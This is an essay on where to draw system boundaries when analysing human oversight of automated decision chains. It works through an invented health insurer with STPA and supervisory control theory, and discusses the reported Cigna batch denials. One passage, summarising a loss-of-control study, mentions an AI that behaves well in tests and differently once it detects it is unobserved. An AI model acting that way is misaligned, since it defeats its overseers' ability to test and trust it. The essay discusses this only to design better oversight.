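# Where to draw system boundaries for human oversight of automated decision chains

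## Decision chains and the people who oversee them

Human oversight of automated decisions means putting people in a position to notice and correct a machine's errors. Governments and companies now use software to help decide who gets welfare benefits and loans, which job applicants reach an interview and which medical bills an insurer pays. Most of these outcomes come from a decision chain, a sequence of automated and human steps that turns an input (a claim form, say) into an action affecting someone (a refusal letter). One program reads the form, another scores it, a rule compares the score with a threshold, a clerk looks at a screen, and a mail system sends the letter.

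An overseer is a person whose job is to notice and correct faults in such a chain. How much control she has depends partly on how much of the chain one looks at. A clerk who can reverse any score on her screen has a lot of control over those scores, but she may have little influence over the applicants as a group if an earlier program has already decided which of them she sees. So anyone who analyses oversight has to draw a system boundary, which separates what the analyst covers and treats as changeable from what the analyst takes as given. Anything outside the boundary that still affects the outcome is the environment.

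Engineers have long used the terms "system" and "environment". Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for working out in advance how control over a hazardous system could fail, calls a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst". The analyst therefore chooses the boundary, and Thomas recommends including the parts over which the designers have some control. Engineers at a nuclear plant, for example, have some control over a release of radioactive material but none over the wind that carries it towards a city, so the wind belongs to the environment. The environment is often less obvious in software. The Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation, gives the processor and operating system underneath an application as examples.

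### What "a human in the loop" leaves open

Companies and regulators often describe oversight as having "a human in the loop", but the phrase doesn't specify what the human can do. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives two examples of how widely its uses differ. Computer scientists apply it to an annotator who shapes what a system learns by labeling the training examples for which its predictions are least certain. They also apply it to a manager who could, in theory, override an algorithm's hiring recommendation but may never affect an outcome.

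Official definitions have not settled what "human-in-the-loop" means. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines, quoted in Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, define it as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". A system can meet this definition even if no one ever intervenes. Other writers use the term to mean that the process stops until a person acts, which is a much stronger condition.

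Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace part of the confusion to the metaphor of being "in the loop". A remotely operated machine has a real loop, in which sensors report to a controller, the controller moves the actuators, and the sensors pick up the result. Engineers could put a person into that loop and point to where she was. A system that refuses loans has no such loop by default, because its refusals are not routinely reported back to the sources of its information. In everyday use, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means sending her the emails and expecting nothing in return. Wilson and colleagues, who coined their title by analogy with greenwashing, would rather people ask who is involved, where in the process they sit, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect.

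They are probably too critical of control loops in general. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) model oversight as such a loop, in which overseers monitor a task, assess the risk, decide, intervene and then check the effect. An organisation can run this kind of loop around a loan system, but it has to build the return path itself. Someone must collect the mistaken refusals and take them to whoever sets the threshold.

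An organisation can easily give people an oversight role without giving them power over the decisions. In 2020 Ofqual, the UK exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

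### Gates, veto windows and advance limits

Baum and Laux replace the question of where the person sits with a causal one: what happens if she does nothing?

A gate is a point where the decision chain cannot continue until a person acts. A required signature is the usual example. Baum and Laux reserve "human in the loop" for this case, where no run of the process can produce an effective decision without the person's contribution. A mandatory sign-off is a gate regardless of how much thought the person signing gives it.

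If the process would have produced its output without her, her role is corrective, and Baum and Laux call her a "human on the loop". She can stop, change or override the process, but what she can affect depends on when she can intervene. She may have a veto window, a period in which a person can stop or change an action that otherwise goes ahead. The window can last seconds for someone watching a dashboard, or a whole day for someone checking a batch before its release, as long as it closes before the action takes effect. If she reviews decisions only afterward, such as in a weekly audit of the logs, she can no longer change them and can only change how the system handles later ones.

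The remaining possibility is an advance limit, a rule that people set before the chain runs to restrict what it may do. Baum and Laux give the example of emergency braking in a self-driving car. No passenger can veto a braking manoeuvre that takes a fraction of a second, but a person can set the sensitivity or the trigger distance beforehand. Baum and Laux add the condition that someone must be able to inspect how the system behaves in use and revise the rule, because otherwise the limit is just part of the design.

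The difference between a gate and a veto window is easy to miss. On the scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, a level 5 system carries out its suggestion if the human approves (a gate), and a level 6 system gives the human a limited time to object before it acts (a veto window). On the scale, this is one more step towards machine authority. Baum and Laux consider it a change of kind, but one that shows up only when the person does nothing, because the system then goes ahead under a veto window but not under a gate. A veto holder who intervenes is as necessary to that outcome as someone whose approval was required.

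Baum and Laux deny that a gate gives the stronger protection. A person who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without forming a judgment, meets their definition of a human in the loop but oversees nothing. Wagner (2019) calls human decisions that rely on a system's recommendations in this way "quasi-automation", a term the EDPS takes up. Baum and Laux count a person as an overseer only if that person is systematically prepared, can monitor the process consciously, and can intervene to "substantially" reduce the risks. They admit that nobody has a settled measure of what is substantial enough.

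They also hold that overseeing is always corrective. This is more contentious than it sounds because it makes the person at the gate, when she signs off, part of what needs overseeing. She may also be an overseer, and sometimes nobody else is available, but then she is checking a process she helps to run. Gaube and colleagues make a similar separation in a hospital, where the radiologist who reads scans with an AI tool belongs to the task, while the senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses belongs to the oversight. Their layers consist of roles, so one radiologist can work in both, for instance by overriding a wrong output and then reporting the pattern to the people who maintain the tool.

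None of these positions guarantees influence. Formal authority is the recorded right to decide, whereas real authority is effective influence over the decision, which takes information, time and freedom to disagree. A superior with too many decisions to oversee can lose real authority while keeping formal authority. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) showed this with a model in which a poorly informed boss does best to approve whatever her subordinate proposes.

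### An invented insurer

The health insurer in this example does not exist, and its numbers are invented too.

An insurer receives 10,000 claims a day. A model bought from a vendor scores each claim, and a threshold rule flags 1,200 of them as not payable. The other 8,800 go to payment. Of the flagged claims, 120 are flagged wrongly, so one flag in ten would deny a patient money that the insurer owes. Eight reviewers each spend six hours a day on the flagged claims. That totals 2,880 minutes, or 2.4 minutes per claim, while a careful review takes 12 minutes.

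The insurer could arrange the last step in two ways:

- **Version A:** denial letters go out at 18:00 unless a reviewer has released the claim.
- **Version B:** no denial letter goes out without a reviewer's signature.

Patients can appeal in both versions.

Version A sends each denial letter unless a reviewer vetoes it in time, while version B sends a letter only after a reviewer approves it. If all eight reviewers called in sick on the same day, version A would still send denial letters to 1,200 patients that evening, 120 of them wrongly, and version B would send none.

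The comparison is less clear on an ordinary day. Eight people who review carefully can get through 240 claims. In version A, the other 960 denials go out unreviewed at 18:00, and if the reviewers picked their 240 at random, those letters contain about 96 of the 120 mistakes. In version B, those 960 claims wait, and the next day brings 1,200 more. By the end of a five-day week, 4,800 patients have no answer, which also harms people with hospital bills. The insurer can hire more reviewers, flag fewer claims, or let the reviewers sign faster, at 2.4 minutes or less per claim, which is probably the cheapest option in the short run.

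Something close to version B seems to have existed at the American insurer Cigna. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that an algorithm there flagged claims for tests that the company did not accept for the patient's diagnosis. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so there was a gate, but the doctors signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The invented reviewers have 2.4 minutes, which is 120 times as long.

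Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. The counts come from a company spreadsheet, and former Cigna doctors told the reporters that the figures meant denials. Patients have since sued, and on 30 October 2026 they asked a federal court in California to approve a class of 3 million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

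Baum and Laux point out that the classification depends on which process one has in mind, so even the statement that version B has a gate needs qualifying. A reviewer's signature is necessary for denial letters, though not any particular reviewer's. It is not necessary for the handling of claims as a whole, because 8,800 of the 10,000 claims reach a result without any reviewer.

Insurers and their critics disagree about how much of the decision chain to consider. In July 2026 UnitedHealth's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters that AI does not determine whether care is approved or denied. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter, who works for a company that handles billing for hospitals and doctors, accepted that as technically true but objected that the software determines which requests risk a denial. The two could agree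 on every fact and still disagree about who controls the outcome, because DeVeydt is describing the final step and Sutter is describing the whole process.

An appeal can reverse a single denial after the letter has gone out, but the patient has to start it. The next day's claims still go through the same model and threshold unless the insurer acts on what it learns. Few patients appeal. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a denial from its system, according to a company document that ProPublica obtained. If the invented patients appealed at that rate and the reviewers caught nothing, 6 of the day's 120 wrongly denied patients would appeal. One Cigna patient who persisted, a physician with a $350 bill for a vitamin D test, won his case before an outside reviewer seven months after the test.

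Figures for Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the US public insurance programme for older people, look similar. In 2023 patients appealed about 12% of 3.2 million denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry. The share of all denials that were wrong may be lower, since patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal. Even so, an insurer cannot assume that a denial was right because the patient didn’t appeal.

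Even with a better model, the invented insurer would need to know whether its reviewers can stop mistakes, because the model would still make some. Improving the model would certainly help, and the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, supports doing that first. It states that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a faulty design and should stay out of use until someone fixes it.

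That comes down to four questions:

- What is inside the boundary? It could be the eight reviewers and their screens, or it could also take in the threshold, the vendor's model and the mail run at 18:00.
- Do the reviewer's commands suffice? If the model starts misreading one hospital's billing codes, releasing claims one at a time may not be enough.
- Can she see what is wrong with a claim, and judge it, in the time she has?
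- How could anyone check? A log with 1,200 signatures proves that people signed 1,200 times. To find out how many of the 120 mistakes they stopped, someone would have to know which claims those were.

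## How to choose what lies inside the boundary

The hypothetical insurer could define the system it oversees as the vendor's model alone, the model and the eight reviewers, or everything from the vendor's contract to the desk that receives patients' appeals. The technology does not determine which boundary to choose. According to the Eclipse Trustable Software Framework's *RAFIA STPA glossary*, which defines terms for software hazard analysis, a boundary may mark only a division of responsibility. However, some choices hide faults that the analyst should find.

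### Rules for drawing the line

C. West Churchman, an American systems theorist, gave a short test in *The Systems Approach* (1968). Something belongs inside the boundary if it matters to the purpose and we can do something about it. If it matters but we can do nothing about it, it belongs to the environment.

The vendor's model matters to the insurer's patients, but whether "we" can do anything about it depends on who "we" are. A reviewer can't change the model, while the insurer's purchasing department can demand a correction or buy a different one.

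"Purpose" is also open to interpretation. In 1971 Churchman listed nine conditions for a well-designed system, which the Open University summarises in its teaching material. They include a measure of performance, a client whose interests the system serves and a decision maker who can change its performance. Suppose the insurer measures the number of claims it closes each day. Version A, which mails a denial at 18:00 for every flagged claim that no reviewer has released, then performs perfectly, because all 1,200 flagged claims have an answer by evening. If the client is the patient and the measure is wrong denials, Version A fails. Two analysts can apply Churchman's test honestly and draw different boundaries because they disagree about whom the claims process is for.

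In *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005), Erik Hollnagel and David Woods treat a person and a machine working together as a joint cognitive system, which includes whatever the pair must control to do its job and is able to control. The University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering* adds that analysts have to make the boundary explicit because it depends on the joint system's purpose. For the insurer, the pair is a reviewer and her screen. To stop wrong denials, they need some control over the 18:00 mail run. They can take individual claims off its list but can't change its time, so the time falls outside the boundary. Noting this exclusion is useful because it identifies something the reviewer needs to control but can't.

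The *STPA Handbook* puts whatever the designers have some control over inside the boundary. This rule gives a wider boundary, because the people who designed the insurer's process chose the hour, the threshold and the number of reviewers. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) applies the rule to a chemical plant. Its first diagram shows the plant surrounded by a corporate manager, a sales department and the neighbouring community. Thomas then supposes that the analysts can get information about the plant and fix problems in it, so he draws the boundary around the plant. Being able to get information is an extra condition, and it is sensible because the insurer can do less about updates to the model if the vendor won't tell it when they happen.

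All three rules depend on control, so "can act" has to mean having the power to act, whether or not anyone is willing to use it. Otherwise, an organisation can exploit the rules by treating its own choices as fixed. If the claims director announces that headcount is not up for discussion, for example, staffing starts to look like part of the environment, even though the finance director could change it tomorrow.

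Werner Ulrich, who built on Churchman's work, mainly asked who draws the boundary and who bears its effects without having a say. At the insurer, managers draw it and patients bear the effects. An analyst can't use this approach to decide whether the mail scheduler belongs inside, but it gives her a reason to show the proposed boundary to someone who represents patients, who would be unlikely to agree to leave appeals outside.

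*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) describes the mistake of modelling an algorithm without the people who use it. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) makes much the same point about software that predicts where crime will happen. Even after engineers correct a bias in the model's output, police officers can use their discretion to make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police, and data from those arrests may then train the next model. Dobbe would therefore draw the boundary to include both where the data comes from and where officers use the tool. If the insurer's reviewers released more claims from hospitals whose billing staff telephone them, the insurer could have a similar problem that no fairness test on the model's scores would detect.

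### Three boundaries for one insurer

These are the three boundaries, with the faults an analyst would miss under each.

| Boundary | What the analyst can propose to change | Faults she misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Training data, inputs, scoring method | Too few reviewers; letters that leave before anyone has read the claim; releases that don't reach the mail run; appeals from which nobody learns |
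| Model and reviewers | The above, plus screens, training and the order of the queue | The 18:00 deadline; staffing; the threshold; unannounced updates from the vendor; appeals |
| Whole chain, with vendor, letter scheduler, staffing managers and appeals | The above, plus the contract, the threshold, the mail schedule, headcount, the wording of letters and the handling of appeals | Hospitals' own coding errors; the law on who must review a claim; patients who never file one |

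An analyst who looks only at the model can still do a lot of good, but she can't compare improving the model with hiring more reviewers, because the reviewers aren't in her analysis. In version A, 96 wrong letters a day get past eight careful reviewers. If the vendor halved the wrong flags and the total number of flags stayed at 1,200, that would fall to 48. To get down to 48 by hiring instead, the insurer would need 24 reviewers to carefully review 720 claims a day. (Both calculations assume that a careful review catches every mistake.) Improving the model may well be cheaper than tripling the staff.

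Once she includes the reviewers, she can see that each claim needs 12 minutes and gets 2.4. The causes of this shortage are still outside the boundary, so she can only recommend better training, a faster screen or a smarter order for the queue. These might help, but if wrong letters keep going out, the reviewers are the only people left to blame.

Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, a master's thesis at MIT, recounts how a nurse at a Tennessee hospital in 2017 gave a patient vecuronium instead of the sedative Versed, and the patient died. The unit was badly short of staff. The nurse worked as a "floater", moving between departments, and so had less experience of radiology tasks than a specialised nurse. The digital cabinet that dispensed the drug had undergone a hazard analysis and the nurse had years of training, but nobody had examined as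 carefully the conditions in which the nurse used the cabinet. Prosecutors charged the nurse, but the managers who had put her in that position didn't face the same scrutiny.

Harrington says hazard analyses often include people only at the operator level, if at all. She wrote the thesis to promote a method her supervisor invented, so she isn't neutral, but the staffing shortage exists whichever method analysts use.

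With the whole chain inside the boundary, the analyst can propose changes to headcount and to the mail run. But she also has more people to interview and more contracts to read, which leaves her less time to study the reviewer's screen, where a badly placed button could also cause wrong denials.

### One person, two roles

Whether someone is a gate or a corrector depends on the process in question, as the first section noted, and choosing a process also means drawing a boundary. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that waits for the driver to confirm each lane change but picks its own route around traffic unless she overrides it. The same driver is therefore a gate for lane changes but only a corrector for routing.

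In version A, if the process is sending denial letters, the reviewer is a corrector, because the letters go out with or without her. If the process is releasing flagged claims for payment, she is a gate, because the insurer pays a flagged claim that day only if a reviewer releases it. So the insurer could truthfully announce that a human approves every release, even though, as a patient's lawyer could point out, no human has to approve a denial.

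The boundary in Version B can also be drawn in two places. Because each letter needs a signature, the reviewer is a gate if the process ends with the letter. But a claim can sit unsigned for a month, leaving the patient unpaid without any human acting, so if the process ends with an unpaid patient, the reviewer is a corrector in both versions. This goes a little beyond Baum and Laux, who define the roles by whether the process produces a decision. A claim left pending isn't obviously a decision, though the difference may not matter to a patient who owes a hospital money.

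The analyst chooses which process to assess, and can make this choice less arbitrary by ending the process at its effect on a person, such as whether a patient receives money, instead of at a document. An insurer that ends the process at a reviewer's click can nearly always describe it in a way that makes a human necessary. Courts also have to decide where a process starts and ends. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision.

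### The case for including appeals

If the process ends with the patient, what the patient can do about the decision also falls inside the boundary. Crick (2026) argues in *Human rights in the loop* that notice, reasons, challenge and redress belong inside the same system boundary as monitoring and technical intervention. Crick is chief scientific adviser at a UK government department and wrote in a personal capacity. He points out that the operator is not the only person whose agency matters. The person subject to the decision may not know that AI influenced it, and a general account of how the system works may tell her little about her own case.

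Version A's letter belongs inside the boundary under any of the control rules, because the insurer writes it. Suppose the letter says only that the treatment doesn't meet the insurer's criteria. The patient can't tell that the model found a mismatch between a billing code and her diagnosis. If the letter named the code, she could ask her doctor's office to check it, and a two-minute correction might settle the claim.

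Dobbe supports the same conclusion with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. An official risk classification system played a part. Many families fell into debt, and some had to sell their homes or cars. Dobbe argues that the people in charge of the system needed a model of the process that included how a wrong accusation affects a family's finances and health. They could have used such a model to derive rules to prevent unjustified accusations, including proper legal protection for families who disputed the result.

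Including appeals is risky because an insurer could cite them as a safeguard to excuse weak review, arguing that patients can always complain. But few patients do, and the rest go without their money. So the analyst should count the harm as beginning when the denial letter goes out, and treat the appeal as a way of limiting it. Appeals are also one of the few ways the insurer can learn that a denial was wrong, if someone passes the result on.

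### STPA, worked through on version A

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) rests on MIT engineer Nancy Leveson's idea that accidents come from inadequate control and can happen without any part breaking. In the *STPA Handbook*, which teaches the method, she gives the example of car ferries in Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The ferries carried the cars with their engines off, so nobody could drive them away on arrival, even though every device had worked as its designers intended.

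The insurer could be in the same position. Even if the vendor kept its promise that nine in ten flags are right, the reviewers worked carefully all day, and the scheduler printed exactly on schedule, 96 patients would still get wrong letters.

Thomas divides the method into four steps.

**Losses and hazards.** A loss is anything the stakeholders find unacceptable. For the insurer:

- L-1: A patient goes without money that the insurer owes.
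- L-2: A patient's health suffers because she puts off or gives up care.
- L-3: The insurer pays money it doesn't owe.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. The Eclipse Trustable Software Framework passes on the *STPA Handbook*'s advice on wording. Hazards should describe the whole system and not name a component, should concern something that designers and operators can control or manage, and should avoid vague words such as "unsafe". "The model is inaccurate" fails because it names a component. These would do:

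- H-1: A denial letter is on its way for a claim that the insurer owes [L-1, L-2].
- H-2: A payable claim has gone unanswered past the date when payment was due [L-1, L-2].
- H-3: A payment is on its way for a claim that the insurer doesn't owe [L-3].

The worst-case condition for H-1 might be a patient who reads the letter, believes it and cancels her next scan. H-2 hardly arises in version A, but it is on the list because an insurer that fixed H-1 by holding letters back would create it. The analyst then rewrites each hazard as a system constraint that rules it out, such as "the insurer sends no denial letter for a claim it owes".

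**The control structure.** The analyst now draws who commands whom, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. Thomas has one for a self-driving car trial that includes the safety driver but also trainers, test planners, safety engineers, the people who review each drive afterwards and the managers of the programme. In table form, and with a few more invented details, the insurer's could look like this:

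| Controller | Commands | Feedback received |
|---|---|---|
| Claims managers | Set headcount, threshold and hour of the mail run | Daily counts of claims reviewed and released |
| Vendor | Updates the model | Complaints, if the insurer forwards them |
| Reviewers | Release a claim | The claim, its score and the reason for the flag |
| Letter scheduler | Sends a denial letter | The list of released claims |
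| Appeals staff | Reverse a denial | The patient's appeal |

The appeals staff learn which denials were wrong, but they have no channel for telling the managers, the vendor or the reviewers. The managers also cannot tell from their counts whether the reviewers released the right claims.

The Eclipse Trustable Software Framework warns that a diagram like this does not assume that a controller's commands will be obeyed. The feedback shown in the diagram may also arrive late, wrong or not at all.

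**Unsafe control actions.** Using STPA, the analyst checks four ways each command could cause a hazard. Someone may fail to give the command, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for too short or too long a time. Duration matters only for commands that last. Releasing a claim takes one click, so the last row uses a different command, a temporary rise in the threshold that makes the rule flag fewer claims while the vendor repairs a fault.

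| Type | Example in version A | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A reviewer does not release a payable claim before 18:00 | H-1 |
| Given, and harmful | A reviewer releases a claim that the insurer doesn't owe | H-3 |
| Wrong time or order | A reviewer releases a payable claim after the scheduler has drawn up its list | H-1 |
| Wrong duration | Managers restore the old threshold before the vendor has finished the repair | H-1 |
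| | Managers leave the raised threshold in place for months afterwards | H-3 |

Reversing the first row gives the rule that reviewers must release every payable claim before 18:00. To be sure of following it, they would have to read all 1,200 claims carefully, which takes 14,400 minutes. That would require 40 reviewers, and the insurer has eight. An analyst whose boundary contains only the model and the reviewers would still write the rule into the reviewers' procedures, because she has nowhere else to put it, even though eight reviewers could not be sure of following it.

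If the managers are inside the boundary, the rule can apply to them instead, because they control headcount, the threshold and the mail run. But holding back letters for unreviewed claims would cause H-2, and flagging fewer claims would cause H-3. A formal test of controllability can determine whether any combination of the available commands could keep the chain out of all three hazards.

**Loss scenarios.** The last step is to ask why each unsafe action would happen, and why a correct command might have no effect.

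Many of the answers concern the controller's beliefs, which analysts call her process model. According to Thomas, it contains the current state of the process, the ways that state can change and the relationships among the variables, and feedback keeps it up to date. The *STPA Handbook* describes a Tupolev aircraft's landing in Moscow in 2012. The plane touched down so softly, in a crosswind, that the switches meant to detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers stayed shut. The pilots believed the reversers would open as they always had, and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The plane sped up and hit a highway embankment.

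A reviewer can also be mistaken in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose the vendor updates the model one weekend and tells nobody. The new version misreads a billing code used by one hospital, and from Monday this causes 30 of the 120 wrong flags each day. Flags on that code had almost always been right for months, so the reviewer gives them only a quick look. She isn't being lazy, since her belief that these flags were reliable was correct until the update.

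It could take a long time for anyone to correct her. If the eight reviewers open a fifth of the flagged claims at random, they see six of the 30 on a given day. Most reviewers see one or none, so nobody notices a pattern. At Cigna's estimated appeal rate of 5%, the hospital's patients file one or two appeals for each day of wrong denials, and those appeals arrive weeks later at a different desk. Meanwhile, managers see in their report that the team has handled its usual number of claims.

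A correct command can also fail. A reviewer works out that a claim is payable and releases it at 17:50, but the scheduler had already made its list at 17:30, so the letter still goes out. Her screen shows "released", so an investigator who looked only at the screen log would conclude that the oversight had worked.

Each scenario suggests a repair. The vendor must announce its updates, someone must add up wrong flags by hospital, appeals staff must report reversals to the reviewers, and the scheduler must recheck its list at the moment of sending. Most of these repairs give people feedback they lacked, which can work better than telling them to be careful. In a flight simulator at the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking pedals that held up well in real aircraft. The simulator did not show the slight dip of the nose as a plane comes to a stop, so the pilots braked longer and harder than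 they needed to. Leveson recommended improving the software to provide the missing cue.

It is less clear how much to trust STPA. The *STPA Handbook* claims that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older techniques found and many more. But the people who developed and teach STPA wrote the handbook, and it refers readers to presentations at their own workshops. Harel (2026) objects that STPA still assumes that people can identify most hazardous scenarios during design, which gets harder as systems spread across many organisations. The vendor's weekend update supports this objection, because an analyst could have foreseen that some update would go wrong, but probably not which billing code it would affect.

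### What a study of AI and loss of control adds

Standard STPA has prompts for wrong beliefs and missing feedback but none specific to AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) aims to supply some. It considers a simple arrangement in which human controllers supervise a process containing an AI system and, for each part of the arrangement, lists how the AI's characteristics could lead the humans to lose control.

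Several of their prompts concern the controller's understanding of the AI. She may overestimate or underestimate its abilities. Her tests may fail to distinguish the goal its makers intended from the slightly different one it learned. Conditions may drift from those it was trained on without the monitoring detecting the change. The AI may also behave well during tests and differently afterwards, because it can detect when people are watching. This last possibility matters for advanced AI agents, but it seems far-fetched for a program that scores insurance claims. Drift is a real worry for the insurer, since hospitals change their codes and doctors adopt new medical tests.

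Barrett and colleagues also list reasons why a controller might see the problem and still do nothing. The organisation may have come to depend on the AI. If the invented insurer turned its model off and gave all 10,000 daily claims the same 12 minutes, it would need about 333 reviewers. A manager who knows that is likely to delay the decision by asking for another week of data. Organisations may also relax their controls after a quiet period because they take the lack of accidents as proof that the precautions were unnecessary. Neither problem would show up in an analysis limited to the reviewer's screen.

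Their worked example is a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb threats. The human officer who receives the flags is part of the controlled process, along with the AI. The controllers are other people, who sample both flagged and unflagged conversations and compare the flags with threats they learn of from other sources. At the insurer, the eight reviewers would likewise be part of the controlled process, and someone else would sample their work as well as the 8,800 claims that no reviewer sees. This is a good arrangement, but an insurer would most easily forget to sample the unflagged claims.

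The example also shows how a list of losses can exclude people. The only loss Barrett and colleagues give is a bomb exploding in a crowded area. A person the agent wrongly flags as a terrorist appears only as a false positive to keep within design criteria. The example was meant to demonstrate a technique, and a real agency would presumably list more losses. But Ulrich's question about who bears the effects is meant to reveal such omissions, and anyone who asked it would quickly have added harm to wrongly flagged people as a second loss.

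They also excluded the management and regulatory layers above the human controller, except to note that these affect the safety constraints she works with. They left out interactions among several AI agents, and systems in which an AI helps the controller. This scope keeps the study manageable, but applied to the insurer without additions, it would leave headcount and the mail schedule in the background. They judged their framework straightforward to apply, but they had tried it on only one imaginary case and did not compare it with any other method. They also say that no hazard analysis can guarantee to find everything.

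### Where to stop

If everything that affects how well people review belonged inside the boundary, the analysis would never end. Staffing affects review, and so does the budget that pays for the staff. Premiums fund that budget, employers choose health plans partly by their premiums, and tax law affects which plans employers offer, so an analysis of a denial letter would have to include the tax code. It would also spread responsibility across so many parties that no manager would have to change anything.

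The regress only works if influence is enough for inclusion. None of the control rules says that. They also require that someone can act on the part in question, and a further condition stops most of the widening: the new part must offer a change that nobody already inside can make. That gives the following rule. Start from the harm to the person affected and work outward, adding a part only if

1. changing it would prevent one of the listed hazards or reduce the loss, in a way that the parts already inside do not allow, and
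2. some person or organisation that runs, buys or supplies part of the chain has the power to make that change, willing or not.

The boundary is wide enough once it includes everything that could affect the hazards and that somebody in the chain can change. Anything that could affect the hazards but that nobody in the chain can change goes on a list of assumptions, with the name of a person who will check it. The Eclipse Trustable Software Framework recommends something similar for hazards beyond the analyst's control, because somebody else may have to manage the risk.

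The insurer's boundary includes headcount, the threshold, the time of the mail run, the vendor's updates, the wording of the letter and the handling of appeals. The budget stays outside because it affects wrong denials through headcount, which is already inside. The same is true of premiums, employers and the tax code behind them. A law requiring a doctor to review every denial would have its own effect on wrong denials, but the insurer can't pass one, so it treats current law as an assumption. A legislator doing her own analysis would put the law inside. The insurer also treats hospitals' coding habits as an assumption, which it can check by watching for a jump in flags from any single hospital.

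The rule leaves room for judgment because people will disagree about how much power a customer has over a vendor. This question gets harder when several organisations run AI agents that act on one another's output. An insurer could also cheat by inviting only the head of the review team, who controls nothing else. The second condition guards against that by counting power held anywhere in the chain, including by people who weren't invited. It would also help to show the list of exclusions to someone who speaks for patients before the work begins.

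The boundary will need redrawing from time to time. Barrett and colleagues, following Leveson, observe that control tends to weaken over the years as organisations grow complacent and people's understanding of a changed process becomes outdated. For example, the insurer's analyst might write down "the vendor updates the model once a year, in January" and name a manager to check it. If updates become weekly, that manager has to reopen the analysis, starting with what the reviewers believe about the flags on their screens.

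## Whether the overseer's commands can prevent the harm

Once the boundary is drawn, the insurer's analyst has a list of the commands inside it. Managers can start or cancel the day's batch, reviewers can release a claim, and in version B somebody can hold back a letter. She can use STPA to find ways each command could go wrong. She also needs to know whether the commands are enough to prevent the harm when people use them together as well as they can.

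Engineers call a chain controllable if the commands available to the overseer can keep it out of harmful states. The form of controllability that best suits a decision chain comes from supervisory control theory. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) sets out this theory for systems that change in steps, such as queues, factories and computer networks.

### Events that nobody can stop

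Ramadge and Wonham describe a system by the sequences of events it can produce. They divide the events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable ones, such as a machine breaking down, which it must always leave enabled. A supervisor is a rule that determines which events may come next, based on the events so far. It cannot force any event to happen.

In one example, a cat and a mouse move through a maze of five rooms with one-way doors. The supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's. It has to keep the animals from being in the same room and make sure both can always get back to where they started. To do this, it shuts the mouse in its room as soon as the cat leaves its own, or shuts the cat in if the mouse leaves first. Waiting until the cat reaches the door that won't close could be too late.

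The general condition for a requirement to be enforceable is

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

where

- L is the set of all event sequences that can physically happen, including unfinished ones;
- K is the set of sequences that the requirement permits, and K̄ (K with a bar) is K together with every beginning of a sequence in K;
- Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events, so K̄Σᵤ contains every permitted beginning followed by one uncontrollable event;
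- ∩ L keeps only those that can really happen;
- ⊆ K̄ means that all of these must still be permitted.

No uncontrollable event may lead from permitted behaviour to forbidden behaviour. Ramadge and Wonham show that a supervisor can produce exactly the permitted sequences of events, K, if and only if this condition holds, provided that K is not empty and contains every beginning of each of its sequences.

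### The test on version A

For one claim that the model will flag, the relevant events are *run* (the batch starts), *flag* (the model flags the claim), *review* (someone reviews the claim carefully) and *letter* (the denial goes out). For simplicity, we assume the reviewer would agree with the flag. The requirement is "no letter before a careful review".

In version A, managers can cancel the batch and keep reviewers away from a claim, so *run* and *review* are controllable. *Flag* is uncontrollable because nobody can stop the model from flagging once the batch has started. *Letter* is also uncontrollable, because the letter scheduler is outside the boundary for this test and sends its letters at 18:00 whether or not anyone has read the claims.

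| Events so far | Permitted? | Next event that nobody can stop |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | Yes | None |
| run | Yes | flag |
| run, flag | Yes | letter |
| run, flag, review | Yes | letter |
| run, flag, review, letter | Yes | None |
| run, flag, letter | No | None |

The third row breaks the condition because a flagged claim that nobody has read yet is permitted, but a letter that nobody can stop can follow, which leads to the forbidden last row.

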